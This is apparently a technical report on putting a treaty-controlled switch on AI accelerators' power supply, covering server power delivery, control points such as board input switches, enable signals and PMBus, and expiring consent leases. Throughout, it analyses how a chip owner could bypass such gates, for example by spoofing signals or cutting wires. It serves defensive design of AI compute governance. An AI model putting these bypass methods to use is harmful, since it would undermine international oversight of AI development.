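# Gating an AI accelerator's power supply from an external verification module

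## Why a treaty might put a switch on a chip's power supply

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, together with the memory packaged beside it. Nvidia's data-center GPUs, such as the H100, are the most common kind. Training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators running for weeks. They are expensive, and only a handful of companies can make them. For those reasons, most proposals for an international limit on AI development rely on tracking accelerators and controlling what they do.

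*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest draft treaties. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work toward superintelligence, and it proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the single additions and multiplications that a chip performs) and require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to sit in a declared, monitored facility. The accelerators could stay in private hands, and the owner, meaning the state or company that physically holds them, would keep the building, the technicians and the tools. If monitoring cannot establish what the chips are doing, Article VII requires the owner to switch them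 off, and inspectors or some other approved mechanism must continually verify that they stay off.

Inspectors can enforce a treaty's limits on AI chips only as long as the owner lets them into the building. A power gate would enforce those limits in hardware. The parties would attach a verification module to each accelerator, a separate device that both sides trust more than the chip, and the accelerator would receive power only while the module authorized it. A chip can't compute without power, so the difficulty is in keeping power from it when the owner has the chip, the board under it and the tools to modify both.

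### The module, and why anyone would trust it

The best-developed proposal for a device of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, divide it into two parts. A guarantee processor collects measurements from the accelerator, checks them against agreed rules and signs a certificate of the result, so the owner can prove compliance without showing anyone the model or the data. A secure enclosure keeps the owner from tampering with the processor or with what it measures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a sealed box around each accelerator, containing a small supervisor processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. The processor can be part of the accelerator, or a technician can add it to an existing machine, for instance in a spare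 expansion slot or in place of the network card.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, gives several reasons to doubt that a treaty could rely on an off-switch inside the chip. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the hardware security of leading companies more than once. Designers of fast chips tend to trade security for speed. In an agreement between the United States and China, at least one side would probably depend on chips whose designer or manufacturer it distrusts. A flaw in silicon usually can't be fixed without replacing the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

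A separate device avoids some of this, because it can be small and slow and its makers can publish the design. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties agree on one design, scan the finished devices for additions and take a random sample apart. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add an option for states that cannot cooperate even that far. Each device would contain two processors, one from each bloc, and lock down whenever their outputs differed. If the device controlled a power supply, either bloc could in principle black out the other's data centers by building a processor that gives a mismatched output on command.

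Both sides of a treaty would find it hard to trust the same device, even a small one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, who found no single technique that gives enough assurance about a chip against a highly capable adversary. Sabotage can hide in circuit blocks bought from a third party, in the chemical doping of individual transistors, or in a die swapped inside the package. The 2026 paper proposes a monitoring device in which no single processor needs both sides' trust. A power gate could use only part of this design, because some component has to operate the switch. The problem of trusting a module is separate from whether an owner can bypass one that works as intended.

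### What power offers as a control point

Every accelerator needs electricity, whoever made it and however it works inside, and no software can change that. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and all of that energy reaches the chip through the board as electric current.

A power switch does not have to keep up with the accelerator's data, unlike an interlock, the version of flexHEG that Petrie and Aarne favor for robust guarantees. Both treat the accelerator as a black box, which makes them easier to adapt to new chips and to chips whose makers will not share their designs. But an interlock sits on the path by which data enters and leaves the accelerator. On an H100, it has to handle about 900 gigabytes per second on the fast links between chips, or about 3 terabytes per second if it sits between the processor and its memory.

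A power-supply switch might also work on existing chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new accelerators with a built-in mechanism would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that states that already track their chips could retrofit them with governance hardware within one to two years of finishing the research.

A power gate cannot distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted chatbot, so consent has to rest on evidence from other sources, such as inspectors, network taps or a guarantee processor. Ma and Forzani (2026) object in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* that full-chip shutdown stops harmless work along with dangerous work and creates a single point of failure. This objection is serious for a treaty meant to let most computing continue, but it matters much less under Article VII,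 where the chips are supposed to be off.

### Absence and refusal

A chip can lack authorization because the verification module is absent or because the module is present and denies it, and a gate that handles one case may fail in the other.

In the first case, the absence test, the owner removes the module, destroys it or lets its battery die, and the accelerator must stay off. A gate passes if it is fail-off, meaning that the accelerator gets no power when the module is missing, dead or sending no signal. Many reasonable-looking designs are not fail-off. For example, if the supply runs unless the module sends a "stop" signal, the owner can defeat the gate by cutting one wire.

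In the refusal test, the module is installed and working but is not permitting the chip to run. The owner can now try to exploit the module, its connections to the board, and perhaps a record of earlier messages that led to permission. Suppose the supply current passes through a connector in the module's housing, but the module blocks power by sending a separate command to a voltage regulator (a circuit that converts the supply to the steady voltage a chip needs). Removing the module breaks the circuit, so the gate passes the absence test. But if the owner leaves the module in and finds a way to send the regulator a contrary command, the chip runs and the gate fails the refusal test.

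Consent also has to expire by itself, because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding, with no internet connection (Petrie, 2025). Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* therefore describes a kind of dead man's switch, in which a counter starts at zero when the chip powers up, rises when a valid license arrives, falls with each operation, and stops the chip when it reaches zero again. Each license must match a fresh random number from the chip, so the owner cannot reuse an old one. For a power gate, the equivalent is a lease, meaning consent that expires after a set time unless the module renews it.

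Petrie suggests that licenses last for days, so that a broken network link does not stop lawful work. But an owner who breaks the agreement just after a renewal can keep using the chip until the license expires.

### Secret cheating, open cheating and the number of chips

Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to escape detection, from overt ones, who break their commitments openly. How strong a power gate must be depends heavily on which kind of adversary owns the chips.

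An owner who cheats secretly has to bypass the gate and then hide the bypass from inspectors, cameras, foreign intelligence services and its own staff. Petrie and Aarne think a state could assign hundreds of specialists to this, while a company would have to rely on a few trusted employees. Against an owner who cheats secretly, the gate can be fairly weak if its enclosure is tamper-evident, meaning that breaking it leaves traces. Suppose the owner has altered 1,000 of 10,000 boards and inspectors open 50 at random. If the alterations are visible, the chance that inspectors find none is about half a percent. An owner who alters only one board will almost certainly avoid detection but will gain almost nothing.

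Evidence of tampering no longer deters an owner that has decided to cheat openly and has expelled the inspectors. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state in this position might assign thousands of technical experts to look for flaws. The only remaining obstacle is that each bypass takes time and money and ruins chips, so the gate can at most give the other parties time to respond.

Either way, the number of working chips is what matters. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit. At the same efficiency, one H100 would need about 32 years, and 10,000 would need a little over a day. In practice, DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips over 56 days, and Meta used 16,000 H100s for the largest Llama 3 model. Petrie's security goal is therefore to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, and Baker and colleagues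 set their scope at thousands of chips for multiple months.

This standard is more forgiving than the one most hardware security has to meet. A thief who wants a model's weights may need to break only one device, but an owner who wants to train a model must repeat the bypass thousands of times, unless it relies on a software flaw that can be found once and exploited on every chip. The need for repetition protects only if each bypass is expensive or slow. Ten thousand H100s cost roughly $310 million at 2025 prices, and a bypass costing $1,000 a chip would add $10 million, or about 3 percent. If each technician could convert four boards a day, a hundred technicians would finish in 25 days. A gate that takes a skilled person two hours to defeat would therefore be an inconvenience to a state, while one that destroys half the chips during the attempt would be a serious obstacle.

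### What the published proposals do about power

Cutting the power is already a standard fallback in treaty proposals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two versions of "emergency chip shutdown". The owner can disconnect a whole data center from its main and backup supplies, which outsiders could check from its power draw, their knowledge of on-site generators, and perhaps thermal images. Or the owner can unplug only the AI servers and show cameras or inspectors that the chips are idle, for example by stacking them on a table. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight treaty proposals, four of which include kill-switches, and treats complete shutdown as the last resort that remains reliable when everything else leaves doubt. It notes that an operator can cut power to an entire facility from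 a single point.

The operator can also restore power from that point. Unplugging the chips fails both tests because it involves no module, so they stay off only while someone watches them.

Other proposals use an external verification module but don't let it control the chip's power. Baker and colleagues describe "off-chip" verification, which checks accelerators with separate devices instead of features inside the chip. These devices only observe the accelerators, using network taps to copy a sample of the data that chips exchange and analog sensors to record quantities such as power draw. Baker and colleagues also mention tamper-proof servers that would refuse to run forbidden workloads, but they are wary of verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

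*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that requiring an unexpired license for any use of a FlexHEG device is "effectively a remote off-switch". It also raises the possibility of accepting a license from any one of a set of governments. This would prevent a single hostile government from blocking an owner's license, but if the owner's own government is in the set, it could break the treaty and keep licensing the devices itself. Requiring a rival government's signature would prevent that, but it would also give the rival a veto over the devices' use. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers this political problem the main objection to remote disablement.

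None of these proposals appears to specify a power gate in detail. Ansari's taxonomy of 20 hardware mechanisms lists power as something to monitor, and its off-switches are on the chip. Petrie's design, the most detailed off-switch among them, puts thousands of small security blocks in the silicon, each of which blocks a piece of essential logic while the power supply stays on. Ma and Forzani propose slowing the chip by restricting its on-chip memory, and they assume that an attacker with physical access still cannot alter the hardware inside the chip. That assumption doesn't cover a switch on a circuit board, which an owner with a soldering iron can reach. Expiring consent and cutting the power both appear in this literature, but in separate proposals, and no published trial shows how long the combination would resist tampering. The evidence has to come from how server boards deliver power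 and what people have already done to them.

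## How power reaches an accelerator

The logic in a modern accelerator runs at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 volts. The building that houses it takes electricity from the grid at thousands of volts, and a series of converters lowers the voltage. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so each time the voltage falls, the current rises by about the same factor. A board that draws 13 amperes at its connector can deliver nearly 900 amperes to the chip a few centimeters away. The size of that current determines where the last converter has to sit, and therefore which parts of the power supply are removed with the chip when someone unplugs its board.

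### From the rack to the board

In *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers*, Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi (2026) describe the power delivery chain that AI data centers have long used. The building supplies each rack with alternating current at 400 to 480 volts. Power supply units in the rack convert this to direct current at about 400 volts, then lower it to 48 to 54 volts in a second stage. Copper bars carry the current along the rack to the servers. Inside a server, one converter usually lowers 48 volts to 12, and the final voltage regulator before the chip lowers 12 volts to the voltage the chip needs.

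Where 50 volts is converted to 12 depends on the rack design. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, compare two generations of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. In the older one, Grace Blackwell, a separate distribution board in each server tray converts 50 volts to 12 and feeds the compute boards, which hold the GPUs. In the newer one, Vera Rubin, 50 volts goes straight to the compute board, which has its own 12-volt converter as well as the final regulators. Nvidia made the change because the new board draws about 4,800 watts, up from 3,000. Delivering 4,800 watts takes 400 amperes at 12 volts but only 96 at 50 volts. Because the heat lost in a conductor rises with the square of the current, the 50-volt feed loses about one-seventeenth as much power.

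A switch on the feed to a compute board would have to interrupt about 250 amperes in a Grace Blackwell tray but only 96 in a Vera Rubin tray, even though the Vera Rubin board uses more power.

Supplying racks at high voltage will change the chain again. Bontigui, Eliahou Ontiveros and Wang (2026) calculate in *Inside the 800VDC Revolution* that a 600-kilowatt rack would need about 12,500 amperes at the usual 48 to 54 volts and 750 amperes at 800 volts. A one-megawatt rack at the lower voltage would need some 200 kilograms of copper bars. In August 2026, Nvidia announced in *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* an 800-volt power rack for the second half of the year. This cabinet stands in the same row as the computing racks and converts the building's alternating current for them.

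Vera Rubin racks do not need the new 800-volt supply, because they draw at most about 220 kilowatts. If one does receive 800 volts, a converter inside the rack lowers it to 50 before it reaches the trays, so the same power gate on the server could work with either supply. In Kyber, Nvidia's next planned rack design, 800 volts will reach the compute blade itself. Nvidia's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories*, from 2025, describes a single converter right beside the GPU that steps 800 volts down to 12. Bontigui and colleagues, writing in May 2026, expect a converter on the blade to produce 50 volts first. Until the blades ship, designers of a gate for Kyber can't count on having a 50-volt supply to switch.

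### Inside the final regulator

The final regulator is usually a set of buck converters working in parallel. In each one, a pair of transistors connects a coil alternately to the 12-volt supply and to ground, several hundred thousand times a second. The coil opposes sudden changes in current, and capacitors after it store charge, so the chip receives a nearly steady voltage. That voltage equals the supply voltage multiplied by the fraction of time the coil is connected to the supply. To get 0.8 volts from 12, the transistors connect the coil to the supply for one-fifteenth of each cycle.

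A coil and its transistors form a phase, which can carry only part of the current. If each phase handles 50 amperes, a regulator for 875 amperes needs 18 of them. A controller chip switches the phases on in turn, a fraction of a cycle apart, so that the current peaks from some fill the dips from others. It also measures the output voltage and lengthens the pulses when it sags. The accelerator can signal the controller to lower the voltage when it has less work to do, and many controllers also accept commands over PMBus, a common two-wire bus for monitoring and adjusting regulators.

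The phases carry all of the chip's current, but the controller is a small component that runs on a few volts. If it stops switching the phases, the chip loses power almost at once. If the capacitors around the chip total 10 millifarads, for example, a current of 875 amperes would lower their voltage by a tenth in about one microsecond. A weak electrical signal to the controller can therefore turn off a chip that uses as much power as a small heater.

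### Why the regulator has to sit beside the chip

Take a chip that uses 700 watts. That is the rated power of an H100 in its server version, and it is also the most that Open Compute Project's *OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) Design Specification v1.5*, an industry standard for plug-in accelerators, allows. Suppose for simplicity that all of the power arrives at 0.8 volts. Current is power divided by voltage, so:

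- at 0.8 volts, 700 ÷ 0.8 = 875 amperes
- at 54 volts, 700 ÷ 54 = about 13 amperes

A conductor loses power as heat equal to the square of the current times its resistance. A piece of copper with a resistance of 0.1 milliohm loses about 77 watts carrying the 875-ampere current at the lower voltage, some 4,500 times the 0.017 watts it loses carrying the 13-ampere current.

The difference is larger for newer accelerators. Chu and colleagues put the Rubin GPU's power at up to 2,300 watts, nearly twice the B200's.

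| Chip power | Current at 0.8 V | Loss across 0.1 milliohm | Current at 54 V | Loss across 0.1 milliohm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 W | 875 A | 77 W | 13 A | 0.02 W |
| 1,000 W | 1,250 A | 156 W | 19 A | 0.03 W |
| 1,200 W (B200) | 1,500 A | 225 W | 22 A | 0.05 W |
| 2,300 W (Rubin) | 2,875 A | 827 W | 43 A | 0.18 W |

Actual currents differ somewhat because part of the power goes to memory and other circuits at higher voltages. But the order of magnitude is right. Zahner and colleagues report projections of 2,000 amperes or more per processor by 2028.

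A copper sheet 5 centimeters wide and 70 micrometers thick, which is a heavy layer for a circuit board, reaches a resistance of 0.1 milliohm in only 2 centimeters. Designers use several layers in parallel to lower the resistance, but the current also has to return to the regulator through a second set of layers, which adds resistance. *Vertical Power Delivery for Emerging Packaging and Integration Platforms* (2023) assumes a typical resistance of a few milliohms between board and silicon. At that resistance, delivering 1,000 amperes would waste more than 4 kilowatts, several times what the chip uses.

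Thick enough copper would solve the resistance problem. Two solid bars, each with a cross-section of about 3.4 square centimeters, could bring 875 amperes to a chip one meter away with the same 77-watt loss. Together they would weigh about 6 kilograms per chip, which is impractical in a server but possible for a determined state.

The harder problem is keeping the voltage steady when the chip's demand jumps. Zahner and colleagues give 5 to 10 percent as the usual tolerance around the intended voltage, and note that a GPU going from idle to full load can change its current by 2,000 amperes per microsecond or more. Every loop of conductor has some inductance, which opposes changes in current and causes a voltage drop proportional to how fast the current changes. A millimeter or so of ordinary wire has about one nanohenry of inductance, enough to drop 2 volts at 2,000 amperes per microsecond,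 which is more than twice the entire supply voltage.

Capacitors beside and underneath the chip cover the first instant of such a jump, and the regulator has to refill them before they run down. To check whether a design can do this, engineers calculate a target impedance, meaning the largest opposition to current that the path may have:

target impedance = allowed dip in voltage ÷ largest jump in current

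If a 0.8-volt chip tolerates a 5 percent dip, or 0.04 volts, and its current can jump by 600 amperes, the impedance of the whole power path has to stay below about 0.07 milliohm, for slow changes in current and for fast ones up to several hundred megahertz. A regulator one meter away would respond far too late to keep the voltage within that limit without a very large bank of capacitors around the chip.

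In practice, the final regulator has to sit within centimeters of the chip. In most servers today it sits beside the chip's package on the same board, but designers want it closer. In simulations by Zahner and colleagues, moving the regulator from 50 millimeters away to directly beneath the silicon cut the loop's inductance by nearly half. Some designs go further and put part of the regulation inside the package.

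The parties to a treaty therefore cannot easily route a chip's 0.8-volt supply out to a switch in a separate box, and an owner who wants to replace the final regulator has to fit the replacement into the same few centimeters.

### Starting the chip in the right order

An accelerator needs several supply voltages, for its main logic, its memory and its links to other chips. Engineers call each voltage, together with the conductors that carry it, a rail. The rails have to come on in a particular order, because current can leak from a powered part of the chip into an unpowered one and damage it. A reset signal holds the logic in a fixed starting state until the voltages settle. Otherwise the logic will start in an unpredictable state. Power sequencing means switching on the rails in the required order and then releasing the reset.

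Two kinds of signal coordinate this. An enable signal switches a regulator on, and a power-good signal indicates that a regulator's output is stable. On many boards, each is a voltage on a wire, near 3.3 volts for yes and near zero for no. Neither signal identifies the device that produced it.

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs, has documented a complete start-up. Its standard grew out of a proposal in Facebook's *Sharing a common form factor for accelerator modules*. Chip makers would mount their accelerators on small boards of one common shape, and up to eight of these accelerator assemblies would plug into a larger carrier board that supplies power and data. (The standard's name for such an assembly is "accelerator module", which has nothing to do with a verification module.) The 2023 version, Open Compute Project's *OCP Accelerator Module (OAM)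 Base Specification r2.0 v0.75*, covers assemblies of up to 1,000 watts and sets out this order:

1. The carrier board switches on the supplies that it feeds to the assembly: a main supply of 44 to 59.5 volts, a small 3.3-volt supply and, on some designs, a 12-volt supply.
2. When all of these are within their limits, the carrier board turns on a power-good signal. The regulators on the assembly use it as their enable signal.
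3. The regulators bring up the assembly's own rails, and the carrier board starts the clock signals that the chip needs.
4. When every rail on the assembly is within its limits, the assembly sends a power-good signal back to the carrier board.
5. The carrier board waits at least 100 milliseconds and then releases the chip from reset.

The carrier board can therefore prevent a start at several points. If it withholds the main supply, the assembly has almost no power. If it withholds the enable signal, the assembly has 54 volts, but the regulators do not produce the voltages the chip runs on. If it withholds only the release from reset, the chip has full power but cannot compute.

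Under the same specification, a severely overheated assembly should shut down all of its rails, and the carrier board should turn off every supply that feeds it. A carrier board that follows this rule can already cut an assembly's power, but its designers included that mechanism to prevent damage and had no reason to protect it against the owner.

A graphics card starts in a similar way, but the command comes from part of the GPU itself. On Nvidia's GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer card from 2017, the computer supplies 12 volts and 3.3 volts, and the card generates the other voltages it needs. A small part of the GPU comes on first and sends the enable signal to the card's main regulator. The regulator raises its output to about 1 volt and turns on its power-good signal, which releases the GPU from reset. If the power-good signal never comes, the GPU stays in reset even when it has power.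 If the GPU later gets too hot, it shuts down its own supply by turning off the enable signal.

In the Open Compute design, the enable signal passes from the carrier board to the assembly. On this graphics card, the signal stays within the card, so an external module could cut off the incoming 12 volts but could not control the enable signal unless someone added a wire to the card.

### What comes away with the chip

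An Open Compute assembly is a removable board that holds the chip, its memory, the final regulators and every converter between the 54-volt input and the silicon. The carrier board it plugs into holds the 54-volt distribution, the clocks and the circuits that control the enable and reset signals. All power and data pass between the two boards through a pair of connectors on the underside of the assembly.

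A module on the carrier board can therefore reach the main supply, the enable signal and the reset. Ordinary electronic switches can handle the main supply. A 1,000-watt assembly draws about 19 amperes at 54 volts, or 23 at the lowest permitted voltage. In an example from the Open Compute Project, power peaks at twice the rated level for up to 20 microseconds. A switch that could not handle about 45 amperes for that long might turn off a chip that had consent to run. The module can't reach the assembly's own rails, and if the owner moves the assembly to a different carrier board, the module stays behind. To control those rails, the module would need a connection on the assembly itself, which the chip maker would have to build in or a technician would have to add to every assembly.

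Nvidia's rack systems draw the boundary differently. In a Vera Rubin tray, two GPUs and a general-purpose processor share one compute board with their regulators, so the smallest unit that a person can simply unplug contains two accelerators. The outside supply that each board needs also varies:

| Design | Supply entering the board that holds the chip | Conversion on that board |
|---|---|---|
| Open Compute assembly (up to 1,000 W) | 44–59.5 V | All stages down to the chip's voltage |
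| GeForce GTX 1080 Ti | 12 V | 12 V to about 1 V |
| Grace Blackwell compute board | 12 V | 12 V to about 1 V |
| Vera Rubin compute board | 50 V | 50 V to 12 V, then to about 1 V |
| Kyber compute blade (planned) | 800 V | 800 V to 50 V or 12 V, then to the chip's voltage |

In all of these designs, the final regulator stays with the chip. From Grace Blackwell to Vera Rubin to Kyber, more of the earlier conversion also moves onto the chip's board, so a Vera Rubin compute board removed from its rack still contains every power converter its GPUs need. It lacks the rack's 50-volt supply, but that voltage is close to the 48 volts that telephone exchanges have used for decades.

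## Where a module could cut the power and how it would give consent

A module can keep an accelerator off by opening a switch in its power supply line, or by withholding a signal that a regulator or the chip needs to start. Switches are fairly easy to add to existing racks, but they carry large currents and often cut off many chips at once. A signal needs almost no power, and withholding it can stop a single chip, but on some boards the chip starts even when nothing is sending the signal.

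### Switches in the path of the current

The switch farthest from the chip would be on the feed to the rack. A Vera Rubin rack draws up to about 220 kilowatts. That is 4,400 amperes on the rack's 50-volt bars, but only about 265 amperes in each conductor of a three-phase, 480-volt supply. An industrial contactor, a heavy switch that an electromagnet holds closed against a spring, can interrupt that smaller current. The module would supply the electromagnet's current, or a signal that turns that current on. If the module loses power or someone removes it, the spring opens the switch, so this gate is fail-off.

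An electrician could fit contactors without opening any servers. But a contactor would cut power to the whole rack, including all 72 GPUs, the general-purpose processors and the network switches. The contactor would also stay behind if the owner moved a tray to another rack. When contacts open under load, an arc forms between them. Alternating current helps put the arc out because it passes through zero many times a second. Direct current doesn't, so racks fed with 800 volts of direct current would need a more specialized switch.

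The next place for a switch is the input of the board that holds the chip. Boards that plug into a live 48-volt supply usually already have an electronic switch there to limit the surge of current when the board's capacitors first charge. The module could control that switch or an added one. It would send a steady voltage to keep the switch's transistors conducting, and a resistor would pull the control line to "off" whenever that voltage disappeared.

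This gate is fail-off only as long as the transistors work. Power transistors often fail by short-circuiting, which would leave the board permanently on. A second switch in series would solve that. With a resistance of 1 milliohm, it would waste about 9 of the 4,800 watts that a Vera Rubin compute board draws at 96 amperes.

A switch at the input of a Vera Rubin compute board controls power to two GPUs. In the Open Compute design, a switch could control a single accelerator, but each accelerator assembly plugs straight into the carrier board, so a technician would have to modify the carrier board or insert an adapter under every assembly. Putting one switch in the supply to the whole carrier board would be simpler, but it would turn off all eight assemblies together. The switch would have to carry about 148 amperes at 54 volts if each assembly draws 1,000 watts.

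### Signals that start the regulator or the chip

A module that controls the final regulator's enable signal can turn off one accelerator without having to switch the large supply current itself. It sends a steady voltage for as long as the chip has consent. If the module is missing, a resistor on the enable line determines whether the regulator turns on. The regulator stays off if the resistor connects the line to ground, but turns on if it connects the line to a supply voltage, as designers often do so that a board starts by itself.

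A module on an Open Compute carrier board could control the signal before it reaches the assembly. The GeForce card would need an extra wire and probably a cut in an existing one. In either case, an owner with access to the wire can imitate the signal.

On many boards, the module could control power over PMBus, the two-wire command bus, without new wires, because the management controller (the small computer that supervises a server board) is already connected to it. The module would send digital commands to switch a regulator on or off, and one module could reach every regulator on the bus. But a regulator normally stays in the state set by the last command, so a module that only sends "off" when consent ends would fail the absence test.

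The parties could configure the regulator to stay off after power-up until an "on" command arrives. A chip without a module would then not start, but a chip already running would keep running after the owner unplugged the module. The owner can also override the module by sending commands from other devices on the same bus.

The last control point is the reset line. A module could add its own condition to the power-good signals that normally release the chip from reset. If the line defaults to reset, the chip cannot compute without the module. But the chip stays powered, so this is not strictly a power gate. The chip's state is also harder to check from outside, because a power meter will not read zero.

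### Slowing a chip without stopping it

Many data-center GPUs have an input called a power brake, which lets a server reduce its power draw quickly when a power supply fails. When the input receives a signal, the GPU cuts its clock speed to half or less. *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, a draft standard by Blocker, Bodner and other engineers at Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, requires plug-in accelerator cards to accept a power cap, a command that sets the most power a card may draw.

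Neither control would enforce a treaty. Both are inactive until they receive a signal or command, so a card without a module runs at full speed. Even when slowing works, it only delays the owner. At half speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 2.3 days instead of 1.2. Slowing is more useful as a warning. A module can slow a machine for a few hours before cutting its power, and an operator who has missed every message will notice the drop in speed.

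| Control point | What the module sends | If the module is missing | Accelerators affected | Adding it to existing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack feed | Current that holds a contactor closed | Off | 72 in a Vera Rubin rack | Easy, with no work inside the servers |
| Board input switch | Steady voltage that holds transistors on | Off, unless a transistor has shorted | 1, 2 or 8, depending on the board | Moderate: a switch in the board's supply, or an adapter |
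| Enable signal | Steady voltage, often about 3.3 V | Off or on, depending on one resistor | Usually 1 | Moderate on a carrier board, harder where the signal stays on the card |
| Command bus | Digital "on" and "off" commands | Stays in its last state | 1, or all on the bus | Often easy, because the wires exist |
| Power-good or reset line | Steady voltage that releases the chip | Powered but unable to compute, if the line rests at "reset" | Usually 1 | About as hard as the enable signal |
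| Power brake | Signal to slow down | Full speed | Usually 1 | Easy where the card has the input |

The board's input switch is the best of these for a treaty because it removes all the power, is fail-off and affects few chips. A module could also control the enable signal behind it, so that a shorted transistor in the switch would not be enough to start the chip.

### A control card that already switches servers on

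Some servers already have a removable card that controls whether the main board gets power. The Open Compute Project's standard for these cards is the Data Center Secure Control Module, or DC-SCM. (This "module" is unrelated to a verification module.) The card holds the server's management controller and the security chip that checks its firmware, so that a server maker can use the same card with many boards. *Project Tahoe DC-SCM 2.0* (Kondapalli, Gopal and colleagues, 2023) describes a card from Axiado that uses less than 20 watts.

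The card gets power first. Its security processor checks its own firmware, then the management controller's, then the firmware that starts the server. The management controller reads an identification record from the main board and can also check the board cryptographically. The card sends an enable signal only after these steps, and the main board's standby circuits then come on. The main processors start after the management controller grants further permission. If the card later withdraws the enable signal, the main board loses all its power rails until the signal returns. Kondapalli and colleagues call this a "virtual re-seat" because it has the same effect as pulling out the board and plugging it back in.

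This is close to what a power gate has to do. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the management controller on existing machines with a guarantee processor, and a DC-SCM slot would make the replacement easy.

The card turns the server's main board on and off, but the main board does not necessarily control power to the accelerators. A carrier board with eight accelerators can have its own 54-volt feed, and Blocker and colleagues expect it to have its own management controller with a network connection. For the card to cut that feed, a server maker would have to add a switch to it and connect the switch to the card. The standard also does not specifically provide for removing the card while the server is running, so whether this cuts the power depends on the main board's design.

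The third problem is that the owner controls the card and can update its firmware over the network. On the Tahoe card, a programmable logic chip sits between the security processor and the main board and releases one of the board's reset signals. In the 2023 version, that chip has no secure boot, so nothing checks a signature on its configuration before it starts. A treaty version of the card would need that check and would have to accept only firmware that the treaty's parties have approved.

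### Consent that expires

An owner can defeat a remote "off" command by unplugging a network cable. Encrypting or signing the command would not help, because the owner only needs to stop it from arriving. The other parties could require the module to acknowledge every message, so that they would know something was wrong when an acknowledgement was missing, but the chips would still be running.

A lease runs out unless the module renews it, so an owner who blocks the messages only brings the shutdown closer. For a power gate, a lease could work as follows:

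1. **Request.** Well before the current lease ends, the module asks the treaty's parties for a new one and identifies the accelerators it controls.
2. **Challenge.** The request contains a random number that the module has just generated and has never used before.
3. **Signed reply.** The parties check their evidence that the owner is complying. Those that consent sign a short message containing the random number, the module's identity and the length of the new lease.
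4. **Timer.** The module checks the signatures and the number, discards the number so that nobody can use the reply twice, and resets its timer.
5. **Warning.** If no valid reply has arrived when, say, two days remain, the module alerts the operator.
6. **Orderly shutdown.** In the last hours, the module slows the accelerators and signals the servers to save their work and switch off.
7. **Cut.** When the timer reaches zero, the module stops holding the gate on, whatever the servers are doing.

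Data-center hardware already uses the second and third steps in the opposite direction. Blocker and colleagues require an accelerator to sign its answer to a challenge from the management controller and to include fresh measurements of its firmware.

The timer has to start when the module generates the challenge. If it started when the reply arrived, an owner could obtain consent while still complying, hold the reply back for weeks and deliver it after breaking the agreement.

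The module also needs a clock that the owner cannot slow or pause. If the clock stopped whenever the module lost power, an owner could switch off a few thousand machines just after a renewal and save their unused lease time for later. A module can prevent this by discarding its lease when it loses power, but then every machine in a building needs a new reply after a blackout before it can restart. A battery would keep the clock running through a blackout, but batteries wear out and need replacing.

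Leases do not require a permanent internet connection. A request and its reply are a few hundred bytes each, so the operator of an isolated data center could carry 10,000 of them in and out on a memory stick. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) expect that their design in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* could also work on machines with no outside connection, and that the owner could review everything that leaves the building.

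The design by Petrie and colleagues blocks the accelerator unless its security processor installs a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months. Three months is very long for a power gate. At the rate used earlier for H100s, an owner with 10,000 of them who broke the agreement just after a renewal could perform about 77 times the draft treaty's FLOP limit before a 90-day lease ran out, or about six times the limit with a seven-day lease. Only a lease of about a day would keep the owner below the limit, but it would leave operators a few hours to repair a broken link before their machines lost power. Petrie and colleagues want the interval to be adjustable, so the parties could shorten it in a crisis. However, a shorter interval takes effect only at the next renewal, and an owner who expects trouble can refuse it and keep running until the current lease expires.

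### What false cut-offs cost

A gate that cuts power on any fault will sometimes shut down a chip whose owner has done nothing wrong, for example when a switch fails, a connector works loose or a module crashes. When accelerators train a model together, each one regularly needs results from the others, so losing one usually stops the whole job. The job then has to restart from its last saved state with a replacement accelerator.

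Suppose each gate wrongly trips once in a million hours, or about once in 114 years, and the gates fail independently. With one gate for each accelerator:

average time between interruptions = 1,000,000 hours ÷ number of accelerators

False cut-offs would interrupt a job on 10,000 accelerators once every 100 hours on average, and a job on 100,000 once every 10 hours. The chance of running for a full day without one would be 79 percent for the smaller job and 9 percent for the larger.

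Whether that is tolerable depends on how much work each interruption destroys. If redoing the lost work and restarting take 30 minutes in total, the job on 10,000 accelerators loses about 0.5 percent of its time and the job on 100,000 loses about 5 percent. At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour, each interruption of the larger job would cost $100,000, for a total of about $88 million a year.

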